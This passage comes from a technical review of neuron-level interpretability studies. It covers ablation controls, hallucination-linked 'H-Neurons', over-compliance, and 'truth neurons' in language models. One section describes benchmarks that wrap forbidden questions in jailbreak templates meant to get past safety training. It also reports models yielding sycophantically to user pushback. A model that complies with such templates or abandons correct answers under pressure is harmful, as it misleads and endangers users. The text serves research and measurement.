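A dose of +1 is the normal activation, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and a dose of −1 is the activation from the partner prompt. The neuron in the table had activations of 1.0 and 0.5, so $m$ is 0.75 and Δ is −0.5. Mean ablation is a dose of +0.2, which removes most of that difference. Zero ablation is a dose of −3, far beyond the full reversal at −1, and scaling by 2 is a dose of +5.

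Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on one or two neurons in each of four models and measured how much other components contributed to the model's true-or-false verdict. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions changed almost linearly. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two other doses with a median error of 9% of the response range. Below −1, the response levelled off. An experiment that uses only zero ablation and large values of α could therefore miss the range in which the neuron normally works.

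A smooth curve alone is weak evidence that the neurons have a specific role, because general damage can also grow smoothly with the strength of the scaling. The experiment also needs a control in which random neurons are scaled by the same factors, as in the scaling experiments of Vaddi and Vaddi.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a set of neurons tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and keeping it while ablating its alternatives tests whether it is sufficient. Naganna and colleagues ran both tests in their study of arithmetic in Llama models. They measured the results by circuit faithfulness, or recovery, which is the share of the full model's advantage over the fully ablated model that remains after ablation. The underlying score is the model's raw score for the right answer divided by its highest raw score for any token, so it is 1 when the right answer ranks first. If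 the full model scores 0.9 and the fully ablated one 0.1, a score of 0.8 with only the chosen neurons gives a recovery of 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875, so the set is nearly sufficient. A score of 0.8 with the chosen neurons removed gives the same recovery, but there it means the set is hardly necessary. Both can be true if other neurons can do the same job.

In Llama-3-8B, keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought recovery close to the full model's level for addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons quickly reduced recovery, while removing as many random ones did little. Naganna and colleagues left attention and the first 16 layers untouched, and replaced only the other neurons in the later layers with their average activations. The chosen neurons were therefore sufficient only in a restricted sense, since they could finish the calculation when the rest of the model had prepared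 it.

The recovery score also depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found lower recovery for one well-known circuit with resampling than with mean ablation, and higher recovery when the means came from more prompts. Recovery scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies ablated in the same way.

Patching can also test necessity, by copying activations from a failed run into a successful one, and sufficiency, by copying in the other direction. Naganna and colleagues took problems that the model solved as code or in words but got wrong as bare arithmetic, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

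Such a rescue is weaker evidence of localisation than it may seem. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation copied from a late layer already reflects the computation of every earlier layer in the successful run. A neuron that only passes on the result can therefore restore the behaviour without having computed any of it.

### The controls a sound test needs

The most basic control is to intervene on random neurons, matched to the selected ones in number and layer. Huang made 1,000 random draws of five attention heads, and another 1,000 from the same layers as the selected heads. On fresh examples, silencing a selected head reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. No draw had as large an average effect as the selected set. Huang could make so many draws because each one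 only required averaging effects already measured one head at a time. This method would miss interactions between neurons that researchers silence together. Gao and colleagues compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detection, but describe no such comparison for scaling.

Random neurons used for comparison should also match the selected ones in activity. Most neurons contribute very little at any given token, so silencing a typical one changes little whatever its role. The L1 probe, however, favours neurons with large outputs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies this kind of matching to features, which are directions in a model's activity that a second network has learned to pick out. It compares each feature with five random ones of similar strength at the same tokens. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) adds two useful variations. It silences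 the neurons with the largest weights, and it counts how many random neurons must be silenced to do equal damage.

Cavus and colleagues propose a harder test: intervening on unselected neurons whose activity closely correlates with that of the selected ones. If these neighbours have the same effect, the selected neurons may still cause the behaviour, but the effect is not specific to them. Cavus and colleagues have not yet run this test. It would be especially informative for H-Neurons, because nearly all the ones they examined had such neighbours.

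Researchers also need to check tasks that the neurons should not affect. Huang's selected heads had a larger effect on copying words than on arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly greater than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the result was weaker in a larger repeat (p = 0.274). GPT-2 small got every arithmetic question wrong to begin with, so its accuracy could not fall, and researchers could detect damage only from the probability of the right answer.

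The model must also still write fluently and answer questions, because a model that produces only gibberish or refuses every question gives no false answers. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text and counting refusals and unreadable answers separately would reveal these failures.

Finally, the test needs enough questions to detect an effect of the expected size. With 200 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Asking the same questions before and after the intervention helps, because only the changed answers affect the comparison. Even then, if 30 of 500 answers go from right to wrong and 18 go from wrong to right, the 2.4-point drop in accuracy has a p-value of about 0.08 under McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data. Cavus and colleagues used 500 questions and repeated the test with five random seeds, which is a reasonable minimum for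 effects of a few points.

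## Do wrong answers become rarer when hallucination-linked neurons are suppressed?

The evidence so far doesn't support the idea that a model makes fewer mistakes without its "H-Neurons", although their name suggests it would. Gao and colleagues found that scaling the neurons changes how readily a model goes along with a bad prompt, but their benchmarks don't measure how often it gets a plain factual question wrong. Later researchers measured this with the neurons silenced and found that errors stayed about the same, rose slightly, or fell for some kinds of fact and rose for others.

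The four main experiments all multiplied the activations of selected neurons by a factor α while the model ran. They differed in most other respects:

| Study | Models | Behaviour measured | Range of α | Random neurons as a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | six, 4 to 70 billion parameters | going along with bad prompts | 0 to 3 | none described |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | three, 3 to 8 billion | wrong answers in six subjects | 0 to 3 | at every α |
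| Cavus and colleagues | two, 4 billion | wrong answers to trivia and biomedical questions | 0 to 2 | yes, from the same layers |
| Chen and colleagues | one, 32 billion | errors in academic references | 0 to 4 | only at α = 0 |

### Going along with the prompt

Gao and colleagues think hallucination is one form of over-compliance, their term for a model's tendency to satisfy requests even at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model that can't identify the winner of an obscure election names someone anyway because the user asked for a name. They trace this tendency to pre-training, which rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true. If H-Neurons drive over-compliance, amplifying them should make the model comply more often with bad prompts of all kinds.

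To test this, the researchers measured a compliance rate on each of four benchmarks. In FalseQA, the questions contain a false premise, and the model complies if it answers without correcting it. In part of FaithEval, the prompt includes a document with made-up facts, and the model complies if it adopts them (which is the faithful response in the strict sense). The third benchmark tests sycophancy, or giving in to the user's opinion. The researchers ask a question, reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then ask for a final answer. The model complies if it changes a right answer to a wrong one. The last benchmark has 390 forbidden questions in 13 categories. Each question is placed in a template designed to get past the model's safety training, and the model complies if it gives harmful information.

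Compliance generally rose with α. The average slope was 3.03 for the smaller models and 2.40 for the larger ones. These slopes must be in percentage points per unit of α, because a compliance rate can't rise by 300 points. Going from silenced neurons (α = 0) to tripled ones (α = 3) therefore raised compliance by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones, although some curves rose and then fell.

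These results fit the over-compliance hypothesis, but a simpler explanation may also be that amplification makes the model less competent. A less competent model will miss more false premises and defend its right answers less well when a user doubts them. Strongly amplifying many other sets of neurons might have the same effect, and Gao and colleagues describe no random-neuron control that would rule this out.

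An average slope also combines the effects of suppression (α below 1) and amplification (α above 1). Damage to the model alone could explain a rise in compliance that appeared only under amplification. It would be a much less plausible explanation if suppression reduced compliance below its normal level, since a damaged model shouldn't get better at spotting false premises. The sycophancy rate is also harder to interpret because it covers only questions that the model answered correctly at first, and scaling the neurons may change which questions those are.

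Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying H-Neurons isn't enough for effective control, and that any reduction in hallucination has to be weighed against the model's helpfulness.

The *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, an independent replication on Gemma 3 4B, supports the detection result but casts doubt on the interpretation. It lists 38 H-Neurons, close to the original study's count of roughly 35. A probe on these neurons classified 76.5% of 780 new cases correctly (95% confidence interval 73.6% to 79.5%), compared with 76.9% for the same model in the original study.

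The *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger* describes the effect of intervening on these neurons as "content-following plus format drift" rather than "a clean obedience dial". A model that relies more on the text in its prompt would adopt false facts from a document without becoming more obedient in general. Changes in format could matter because Gao and colleagues scored the FaithEval answers with a rule-based program that looks for the option the model chose. If amplification makes the model phrase its answers differently, the program may misread some of them, which would change the measured compliance rate even if the model's choices stayed the same.

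There is better evidence that a few neurons can affect this kind of behaviour. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) doubled the activations of ten neurons that it had linked to sycophancy in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model then corrected the wrong premise in 36 of 50 prompts, up from 22. None of these prompts had been used to find the neurons. The change is unlikely to be luck, because even in the least favourable case, with 28 prompts improving and 14 getting worse, McNemar's test would give a p-value slightly below 0.05.

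The same intervention raised the model's score on 200 TruthfulQA questions from 98 to 126, so scaling neurons can make wrong answers rarer, at least on questions written to invite them. But this intervention amplified neurons that seem to support corrections, rather than suppressing neurons that predict mistakes. The researchers had also found these neurons using prompts much like the ones in their main test, whereas Gao and colleagues found theirs by comparing right and wrong answers to trivia.

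### Short factual answers

Vaddi and Vaddi tested the effect on wrong answers most directly. They scaled the top-ranked neurons for each of six subjects by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3 in Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each subject, they used 200 questions that they hadn't used to choose the neurons. They also tried each subject's neurons on the other subjects and scaled random neurons by the same factors.

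Silencing a subject's own neurons raised its rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), which would be about seven more wrong answers in 3,600 questions. Scaling them by a factor of three lowered the rate by 0.06 percentage points. For random neurons, the change was about zero at every factor.

This null result is fairly precise. If the p-value comes from comparing the 18 combinations of model and subject, the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 0.2 points to an increase of about 0.6. Silencing the neurons is therefore unlikely to have cut errors by as much as one point on average.

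However, this result is an average over tasks that are rather insensitive to small changes in the model. In five of the six subjects, the model picks from a fixed set of two to five answers, and a small change to the residual stream will alter its choice only if two options were nearly tied. The average could also hide an effect on the general trivia questions, which are the closest to the original study, because Vaddi and Vaddi don't give separate results for each subject.

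They also report only the net change. If silencing the neurons had turned 40 right answers wrong and 33 wrong answers right, the number of wrong answers would have risen by the same seven, even though 73 answers had changed. That would still not help reduce errors, but it would mean that the neurons have some influence on the model's answers.

In the same paper, Vaddi and Vaddi warn that silencing the neurons for one subject could increase hallucination in another, because some of their probes scored below chance on new subjects. Their intervention doesn't support this warning, since silencing neurons chosen for a different subject changed the error rate by only 0.0001.

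Cavus and colleagues did find an effect, but in the wrong direction. They silenced and doubled nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B and seven in MedGemma 4B, using 500 questions and five random seeds for each condition. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

| | Silenced | Normal | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B on BioASQ | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

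Both models were most accurate when Cavus and colleagues left the selected neurons alone, and slightly less accurate when they silenced or doubled them. The researchers interpret the lower accuracy under suppression as confirming that H-Neurons have a causal role. But if these neurons produced wrong answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. The small drops in both cases look more like mild disruption than control over errors.

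The comparison with random neurons is also weaker than the paper suggests. The p-values for suppression, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, come from comparing it with the normal model, not with random neurons. In Gemma, intervening on random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop from the selected neurons. The remaining difference is about five answers in 500, and the researchers didn't test whether it was significant. In MedGemma, intervening on seven random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the 0.9-point drop from silencing the selected ones, so that drop is very weak evidence about what the selected neurons do.

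Even the comparison with the normal model may be less certain than it looks. A drop of 0.9 points is four or five answers in 500. If five answers changed, all in the same direction, the exact p-value would be 0.06, so Cavus and colleagues probably reached 0.026 by pooling the answers from all five seeds. Each dataset had 2,000 questions, so five samples of 500 would have to overlap. Repeated answers to the same question aren't independent, and treating them as if they were makes p-values too small.

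Vankadaru and colleagues also tested steering on medical questions. They steered their four models at a single layer by shifting the activations in a chosen direction instead of multiplying them, so a strength of zero leaves the model unchanged. They tried three targets: the neurons with the highest CETT scores, the main direction of variation in the layer's activity, and the average difference between wrong and right answers. They used 80% of the questions to choose these targets and the rest to test the effects.

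Steering the selected neurons changed the models' output by 0.012 on the study's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so the selected neurons may have slightly more influence than random ones. But stronger steering didn't make right answers reliably more or less common. In 16 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers found no significant difference between targeted steering and the controls after correcting for multiple tests.

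Some of those 16 tests had little chance of detecting an effect. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 wrong answers in total on the automatically generated questions, which leaves about 18 in the fifth of the data used for testing. The null result is more informative for the exam questions, where every model had hundreds of errors to correct.

### Invented references

Chen and colleagues report the most encouraging results, on a task with long answers and frequent errors. They asked nine open models to write academic references from memory on 50 computer science topics, varying the citation style and requesting 5, 10 or 15 references at a time. This gave 108,000 references in all. Each has five fields: title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication).

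The researchers labeled each field as right or wrong by looking up the reference in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. If the reference didn't fully match a record, a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, searched the web for it. Two experts checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 93% of them. Author lists were the hardest field. When asked for 15 references at once, no model got more than 14% of the author lists right.

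Chen and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-32B in more detail. Probes on its residual stream could tell correct fields from incorrect ones with AUROCs of 0.812 to 0.922 when trained and tested on the same field, but only 0.46 to 0.59 when tested on other fields. The researchers conclude that the model encodes errors in each field separately.

At least part of the separation between fields may have a more mundane explanation. The probe for years did best at layer 2 of 64, where a token's vector has taken in very little of its context, so it may have learned mainly which years the model tends to get wrong, which would not help with titles or authors. The separation also varies by model, as the probes transferred noticeably better when the researchers repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B.

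Chen and colleagues then looked for neurons linked to errors in each field. They averaged each neuron's CETT over the tokens of the field and kept only the neurons that their probe picked in more than 60% of its fits to random halves of the data. This left between 30 and 224 neurons per field, out of 1,769,472. A standard result for this kind of stability selection limits the expected number of false selections, $V$:

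$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

Here $q$ is the average number of neurons that the probe picks from each half of the data, $\pi$ is the cutoff of 0.6, and $p$ is the total number of neurons. The limit is about 0.25 if the probe picks 300 neurons each time, and it reaches 1 at about 595. Chen and colleagues put the limit well below 1, so chance alone is unlikely to have produced their lists. The formula doesn't rule out neurons that reliably respond to something else, such as an obscure topic.

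For the intervention, the model wrote about 100 references under each condition, covering ten topics and two styles. It always output the most probable token, so any change in the text came from the intervention. The table shows the percentage of correct entries in each field when the neurons chosen for that field were scaled. In the last column, random neurons were silenced instead.

| Field | Neurons | Silenced | Normal | Doubled | Quadrupled | Random silenced |
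|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 82.8 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 23.7 | 17.5 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 35.1 | 41.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

The results for amplification are the most convincing. Accuracy fell in all five fields when the researchers amplified the neurons twofold, and fell further when they amplified them fourfold. Their test of the fourfold results gave a one-sided p-value of 0.031, or 1/32, the smallest possible with five fields.

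But the researchers have no matching control, because they never amplified random neurons, only silenced them. Amplifying 224 random neurons fourfold might also ruin the model's memory for references. The damage from the title neurons extended beyond titles. Accuracy fell to zero for authors, 10.6% for years and 2.4% for DOIs. Some of this was inevitable, since an invented paper has no real authors or DOI to get right. The output was still almost always valid JSON, the structured format the researchers had requested, but valid JSON can contain false information.

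Suppressing the neurons had mixed results. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points for titles, 6.2 for authors and 0.6 for DOIs, but fell by 2.0 for years and 6.1 for venues, for an average gain of about one point. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 references, so its standard error is about 4 or 5 points, and the standard error of the difference between two percentages is about 6 or 7. None of the five changes is therefore clearly distinguishable from zero. The abstract nevertheless states that suppression improves performance across fields, and the paper includes no statistical test comparing suppression with the normal model.

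Chen and colleagues instead compare suppression with the random control, where it did better in four of the five fields and tied in the other (p = 0.062). This comparison is seriously flawed because the normal model beat the random control in all five fields, so a set of neurons with no effect at all would have passed the test more convincingly than the selected neurons did. Silencing random neurons lowered the score on titles by 16.4 points, which is surprising when the longest list contains only about one neuron in 7,900. Vaddi and Vaddi saw almost no change when they silenced random neurons. Chen and colleagues' random sets may have included a few unusually important neurons, or something else may have differed between the conditions.

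Other entries in the full results are also reason to be cautious about the gains. Accuracy on author lists rose from the normal model's 17.5% to 23.7% when the researchers silenced the author neurons, but it also reached 23.7% when they quadrupled the DOI neurons. It was above normal, too, when they silenced the neurons for any of the other four fields. The fields may share some of their machinery, as Chen and colleagues suggest, but the normal model's score may also have been low by chance.

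The ten topics weren't typical either. The normal model got 76.3% of titles right in this sample, compared with 45.8% over all 50 topics when it wrote five references per request. Comparisons within the sample are still fair because every condition used the same topics, but the results may not carry over to topics the model knows less well. The model also wrote new references each time, so any gain in accuracy may come from citing more famous papers rather than from remembering a paper's details better.

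### Why the results differ

The most plausible reason why Gao and colleagues found an effect and Vaddi and Vaddi didn't is that the two groups measured different things. A neuron could affect whether a model challenges a false premise without affecting whether it can recall the capital of a country. If the model never learned a fact, making it less compliant won't supply the fact. The choice of model can't be the main reason for the different results, because both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

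A less compliant model might, however, admit more often that it doesn't know, and the later studies were poorly suited to detecting this. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 500 wrong. After suppression, it gets 480 right and 400 wrong, and declines to answer the other 120. Wrong answers have fallen by a fifth, but accuracy has dropped from 50% to 48%. Cavus and colleagues count refusals as incorrect, so they would see only the drop in accuracy, which is close to what they found in Gemma. Models rarely decline to answer classification and multiple-choice questions.

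Over-compliance could therefore partly explain the lower accuracy under suppression, but it doesn't explain why doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy. Gao and colleagues also didn't select H-Neurons for any role in deciding whether to answer, since their training data contained no refusals.

Differences in labelling may also matter. Vaddi and Vaddi chose some of their neurons from errors in classification tasks, and there is little reason to expect those to control whether a model invents facts. Cavus and colleagues used trivia and biomedical questions, which are much closer to the original set-up. But they also silenced neurons with negative weights, which may have cancelled part of the effect.

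The number of neurons is a weaker explanation. Cavus and colleagues scaled fewer than ten neurons and Chen and colleagues scaled up to 224, but shorter lists don't always have smaller effects. Quadrupling the 30 DOI neurons lowered accuracy by 16.5 points, more than quadrupling the 78 author neurons or the 51 venue neurons did. The strength of the intervention seems at least as important. Title accuracy collapsed at α = 4, a higher value than any of the other studies used. At α = 2, accuracy in the five fields fell by 2 to 8 points.

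Answer length may explain why references were so sensitive to amplification. A multiple-choice answer can be a single token, so scaling has one chance to change it. A reference takes dozens of tokens, and each one depends on those before it, so a small early change can cause errors in several fields. For example, once the model has written a few words of an invented title, it can't get the authors or the DOI right.

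To separate these explanations, researchers would need to scale the same neurons, and random ones with similar activity, on both trivia questions and false-premise prompts in the same model, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. If suppression turned wrong answers into refusals but left most right answers unchanged, over-compliance would be a good description of what H-Neurons do. If it turned right answers into refusals just as often, the neurons would only affect how willing the model is to answer.

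## Which neurons matter when a model must judge which answer is true?

A model choosing between two given answers can hardly decline to answer, and it doesn't have to recall the answer unaided. Li and colleagues looked for the neurons behind such choices in six instruction-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They conclude that language models contain "truth neurons", which encode truthfulness regardless of subject. A few dozen neurons do strongly affect the choice in some of these models, but several kinds of neuron unrelated to truth would pass the same tests.

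### Integrated gradients and the attribution difference

The questions come from a revised, two-option version of TruthfulQA. Li and colleagues avoided the original multiple-choice version because a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on it without reading the questions. The options appear in random order, and the model replies with only a letter. Models mix upper and lower case, so the probability of an option is the sum of the probabilities of its upper- and lower-case letters.

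They then score each neuron by integrated gradients. They include units in the attention modules as well as feed-forward neurons. If $p$ is the probability of one of the options, $z_j$ the neuron's activation and $b_j$ a baseline value, the score is

$$\text{Attr}_j(p) = (z_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{\,b_j + u\,(z_j - b_j)} du$$

In practice, they average the slope of $p$ over 20 steps and multiply by the distance moved. The slope at the real value alone can mislead because probabilities flatten out near 1. If a neuron has raised the probability of "A" from 0.60 to 0.99, the slope at the end of the path is almost zero, even though the neuron made a large difference.

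As the formula is written, only neuron $j$ varies, so the integral equals the probability with the neuron at its real value minus the probability with it at its baseline. If the baseline is zero, the score estimates how far the probability would fall if we silenced that neuron alone. The method therefore selects neurons by their effect on the probability, unlike the CETT probe.

For each question the researchers subtract the neuron's score for the false option from its score for the true one:

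$$D_j = \text{Attr}_j(p_{\text{true}}) - \text{Attr}_j(p_{\text{false}})$$

A neuron's score must then reach a set percentage of the highest score on a question, and do so on at least 40% of the questions. A t-test with a Bonferroni correction then checks that the neuron's average $D_j$ is above zero. To avoid circular testing, the researchers select neurons on one half of the data and run the t-test on the other half.

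This split protects the t-test but not the main result, the loss of accuracy when the neurons are silenced. Li and colleagues set the percentage threshold by hand for each model, starting at 20% and adjusting it until silencing the neurons noticeably changed performance but the model could still follow instructions. The final thresholds ranged from 1% for Qwen2.5-3B to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. All six models therefore got worse partly because the thresholds were chosen to have a noticeable effect. Because the thresholds differ, the neuron counts also can't be compared between models.

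### Zeroing the truth neurons

The table gives accuracy in percent. The TruthfulQA figures are averages over ten runs, each with a new random order of the options.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | TruthfulQA: normal | Random zeroed | Truth neurons zeroed | TriviaQA: normal → zeroed | MMLU: normal → zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67 | 65.91 | 58.59 | 63.51 → 62.90 | 62.10 → 62.70 |
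| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55 | 55.47 | 49.90 | 58.60 → 55.16 | 51.87 → 44.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76 | 51.42 | 49.38 | 60.07 → 59.46 | 50.81 → 28.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15 | 62.10 | 43.31 | 70.15 → 62.41 | 61.29 → 53.85 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.06 | 58.46 | 50.04 | 63.39 → 52.09 | 45.21 → 44.73 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89 | 61.85 | 49.35 | 59.09 → 49.88 | 58.68 → 55.73 |

Zeroing only 37 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by almost 19 points. This is a real causal effect, since zeroing the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by less than 0.7 points in every model. But random neurons are a weak baseline here too, and zeroing neurons that the same method picks for another two-option task would be more informative.

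The evidence from OLMo-2-7B is much weaker. Its accuracy started less than a point above the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Li and colleagues count its drop of 1.4 points as significant, but their test compares repeated runs on the same questions. It shows that the drop recurs when the options change places, but doesn't show whether it would recur on new questions. With 790 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.8 points, which is larger than the drop.

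After zeroing, four of the six models scored between 49.3% and 50.1%. A model that always answered "A" would score about the same, since the order of the answers is random. This looks more like an inability to choose than the push towards untruthful answers that the researchers describe. Only Llama-3.1-8B fell clearly below 50%. It may have been drawn to the false answers, which in TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions. But if the scoring counted any reply other than a valid letter as wrong, failed replies on 13% of the questions and guesses on the rest would also give about 43%.

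The other two datasets were meant to show that the neurons matter beyond TruthfulQA. For TriviaQA, GPT-4.1 wrote a tempting false answer to pair with each true one. MMLU has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, so guessing scores 25%. Neither test has a random-neuron control, which matters most for OLMo-2-7B. Its MMLU score fell by almost 23 points, to just above guessing, which suggests that zeroing 655 neurons damaged the model's general abilities.

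Yet the same model lost only 0.6 points on TriviaQA, where it had scored 10 points above guessing. General damage or the loss of a general sense of truth should have shown up there too. A narrower fault, such as trouble replying with one of four letters, would fit both results. On TriviaQA the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two options, so a badly formatted reply could not count against the model. Mistral-Nemo showed the opposite pattern, losing 11 points on TriviaQA and half a point on MMLU. It's hard to see one shared truth mechanism in these results.

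### Neurons that would pass without encoding truth

Li and colleagues discard every question the model gets wrong, reasoning that a model without the relevant knowledge can't be used to study how it represents truth. This is sensible, but it means that in every remaining question the true option is also the one to which the model gives the higher probability. The table shows three imaginary neurons. In each case the model gives one option a probability of 0.80 and the other 0.16.

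| What the neuron does | Without it | $D_j$ if the model is right | $D_j$ if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the true option | True option loses 0.10, false option gains 0.10 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Strengthens whichever option the model prefers | Preferred option loses 0.10, the other gains 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Makes the model reply with a letter at all | Preferred option drops to 0.50, the other to 0.10 | +0.24 | −0.24 |

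On questions the model gets right, the first two neurons are indistinguishable, and the third gets the highest score. Subtracting the score for the false option was meant to filter out neurons that help both options, but it only filters out those that help both equally. A neuron that multiplies both probabilities helps the likelier option more. The researchers encountered something similar when their lower thresholds let in neurons whose loss impaired instruction-following.

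In other work, neurons chosen by integrated gradients have turned out to affect more than the behavior they were chosen for. *GKnow* (2026) picked neurons for their effect on stereotyped predictions of gender and zeroed the top 10 or 50. The models became less confident about gender in factual cases too.

In a multiple-choice test, a neuron that helps the model attach a letter to its chosen answer would also look like a truth neuron. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B and on Llama-3.2-3B, one of the six models in the truth-neuron study. Right after the last of four options, probes on the middle layers could predict which option the model would pick. Probes could predict the letter only later, close to the point where the model answers. When the researchers reassigned the letters but left the options in place, the early signal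 stayed with the chosen option and the late one followed the new letter. So the model seems to pick an answer first and attach a letter to it afterwards. A model that lost a neuron used in the second step might still represent which answer was true.

### Changing confidence and changing the verdict

Some neurons change a model's confidence without changing its answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last layer of models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons have unusually long output vectors, which point in directions that the model's final matrix maps almost to zero. The residual stream is rescaled just before that matrix, so adding length in these directions shrinks everything else. The scores of all tokens shrink together, which keeps their order the same but makes the probabilities more even. For example,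 if two options have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%. Shrinking the scores by a third lowers that to 79%.

One such neuron in GPT-2 small is active when a passage repeats earlier text, where the model tends to be very confident. When Stolfo and colleagues held the neuron down to its usual level, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell by up to 70%. The neuron makes the right token slightly less likely when the model is right, and more likely when the model is confidently wrong. The method for finding truth neurons would reject this neuron because it lowers confidence. But silencing two others in the same experiment slightly raised the entropy. A neuron like those, which raises confidence, would score as a truth neuron on any question the model answers correctly.

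*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, where silencing three confidence neurons changed the entropy but hardly changed which tokens the model predicted. Instruction tuning doesn't seem to remove such neurons, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identified largely the same ones before and after tuning.

However, pure confidence neurons can't fully explain Li and colleagues' result. Silencing the truth neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 22% on average, and it also lowered accuracy. Confidence neurons could account for the drop in probability but not the drop in accuracy, because they never change which option the model ranks highest.

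A neuron that strengthens only the model's preference between the answers could do both if the model also leans towards one letter. Suppose the true answer gets a lead of 1.5 from its content and "A" always gets a bonus of 1. The model then picks the true answer in either order, with a lead of 2.5 when it is A and 0.5 when it is B. If we halve the lead from content to 0.75, the model picks the true answer only when it is A. Accuracy across the two orders falls from 100% to 50%, even though the model still prefers the true answer's content.

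Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, found neurons that mostly affected how confident a model was when checking its own work, while the verdict itself depended on a few attention heads. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles, where it marks each attempt either with "this works" or with "not" and the wrong total. They then zeroed fewer than 1% of its neurons, choosing those whose output vectors best matched a probe's direction for success. The probability of "this" after a correct attempt fell from 0.98 to 0.70 (a figure caption gives 0.54), but "this" remained the most likely word. Disabling as few as three attention heads, which look back at the target number, stopped the model from recognising correct solutions.

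The best evidence that single neurons matter to a verdict comes from Ahmad and colleagues, who had models judge single statements "True" or "False", with no lettered options. They replaced the activations of one or two neurons per model with those from the matched statement with the opposite truth value, which shrank the margin between the right and wrong verdict words by 53% to 57%. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this, since the neurons take these values on real statements. The remaining margin still favoured the right verdict on average. In Llama-3-8B, the output vector of the one neuron they changed promotes words such as "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false", so the neuron may output a verdict that other components have computed. They also kept only statements that the model judged correctly.

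### Experiments that would separate the readings

The simplest check is for Li and colleagues to split their existing results by whether the model was right before they silenced the neurons. Silencing them lowered OLMo-2-13B's accuracy from 61.89% to 49.35%. If the neurons only supported true answers, about 12.5% of all answers should have gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. If silencing them reduced the model to guessing, about 31% should have gone from right to wrong and 19% from wrong to right.

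Questions the model gets wrong may not be enough to distinguish neurons that track its beliefs from neurons that strengthen any preference. A model that believes a myth may represent it as true, in which case both kinds of neuron would support the false option. Researchers could keep the A-or-B format but ask something that doesn't depend on truth, such as which option is longer. Silencing neurons for truth or belief should leave performance on this task intact, while silencing neurons for choosing or for letters should impair it. Researchers could also ask the model to write out its answer. If silencing the neurons stopped it from picking the right letter but it still wrote the true answer, the neurons would belong to the step that matches an answer to its letter.

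### Models as fact-checkers and graders

Many developers now use language models to check claims and grade other models' text. No published study seems to have silenced individual neurons while a model checks a claim against evidence or judges whether a summary agrees with its source. The closest work intervenes on larger parts of the model.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five models on five judging tasks. One task, MultiNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to checking a summary against its source. They traced the components a model uses to give a rating from 1 to 5 and those it uses to give a verdict such as "yes" or "no", and called the overlap a "Latent Evaluator". When they zeroed connections in the overlap step by step, the ratings collapsed in the four models they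 class as modular.

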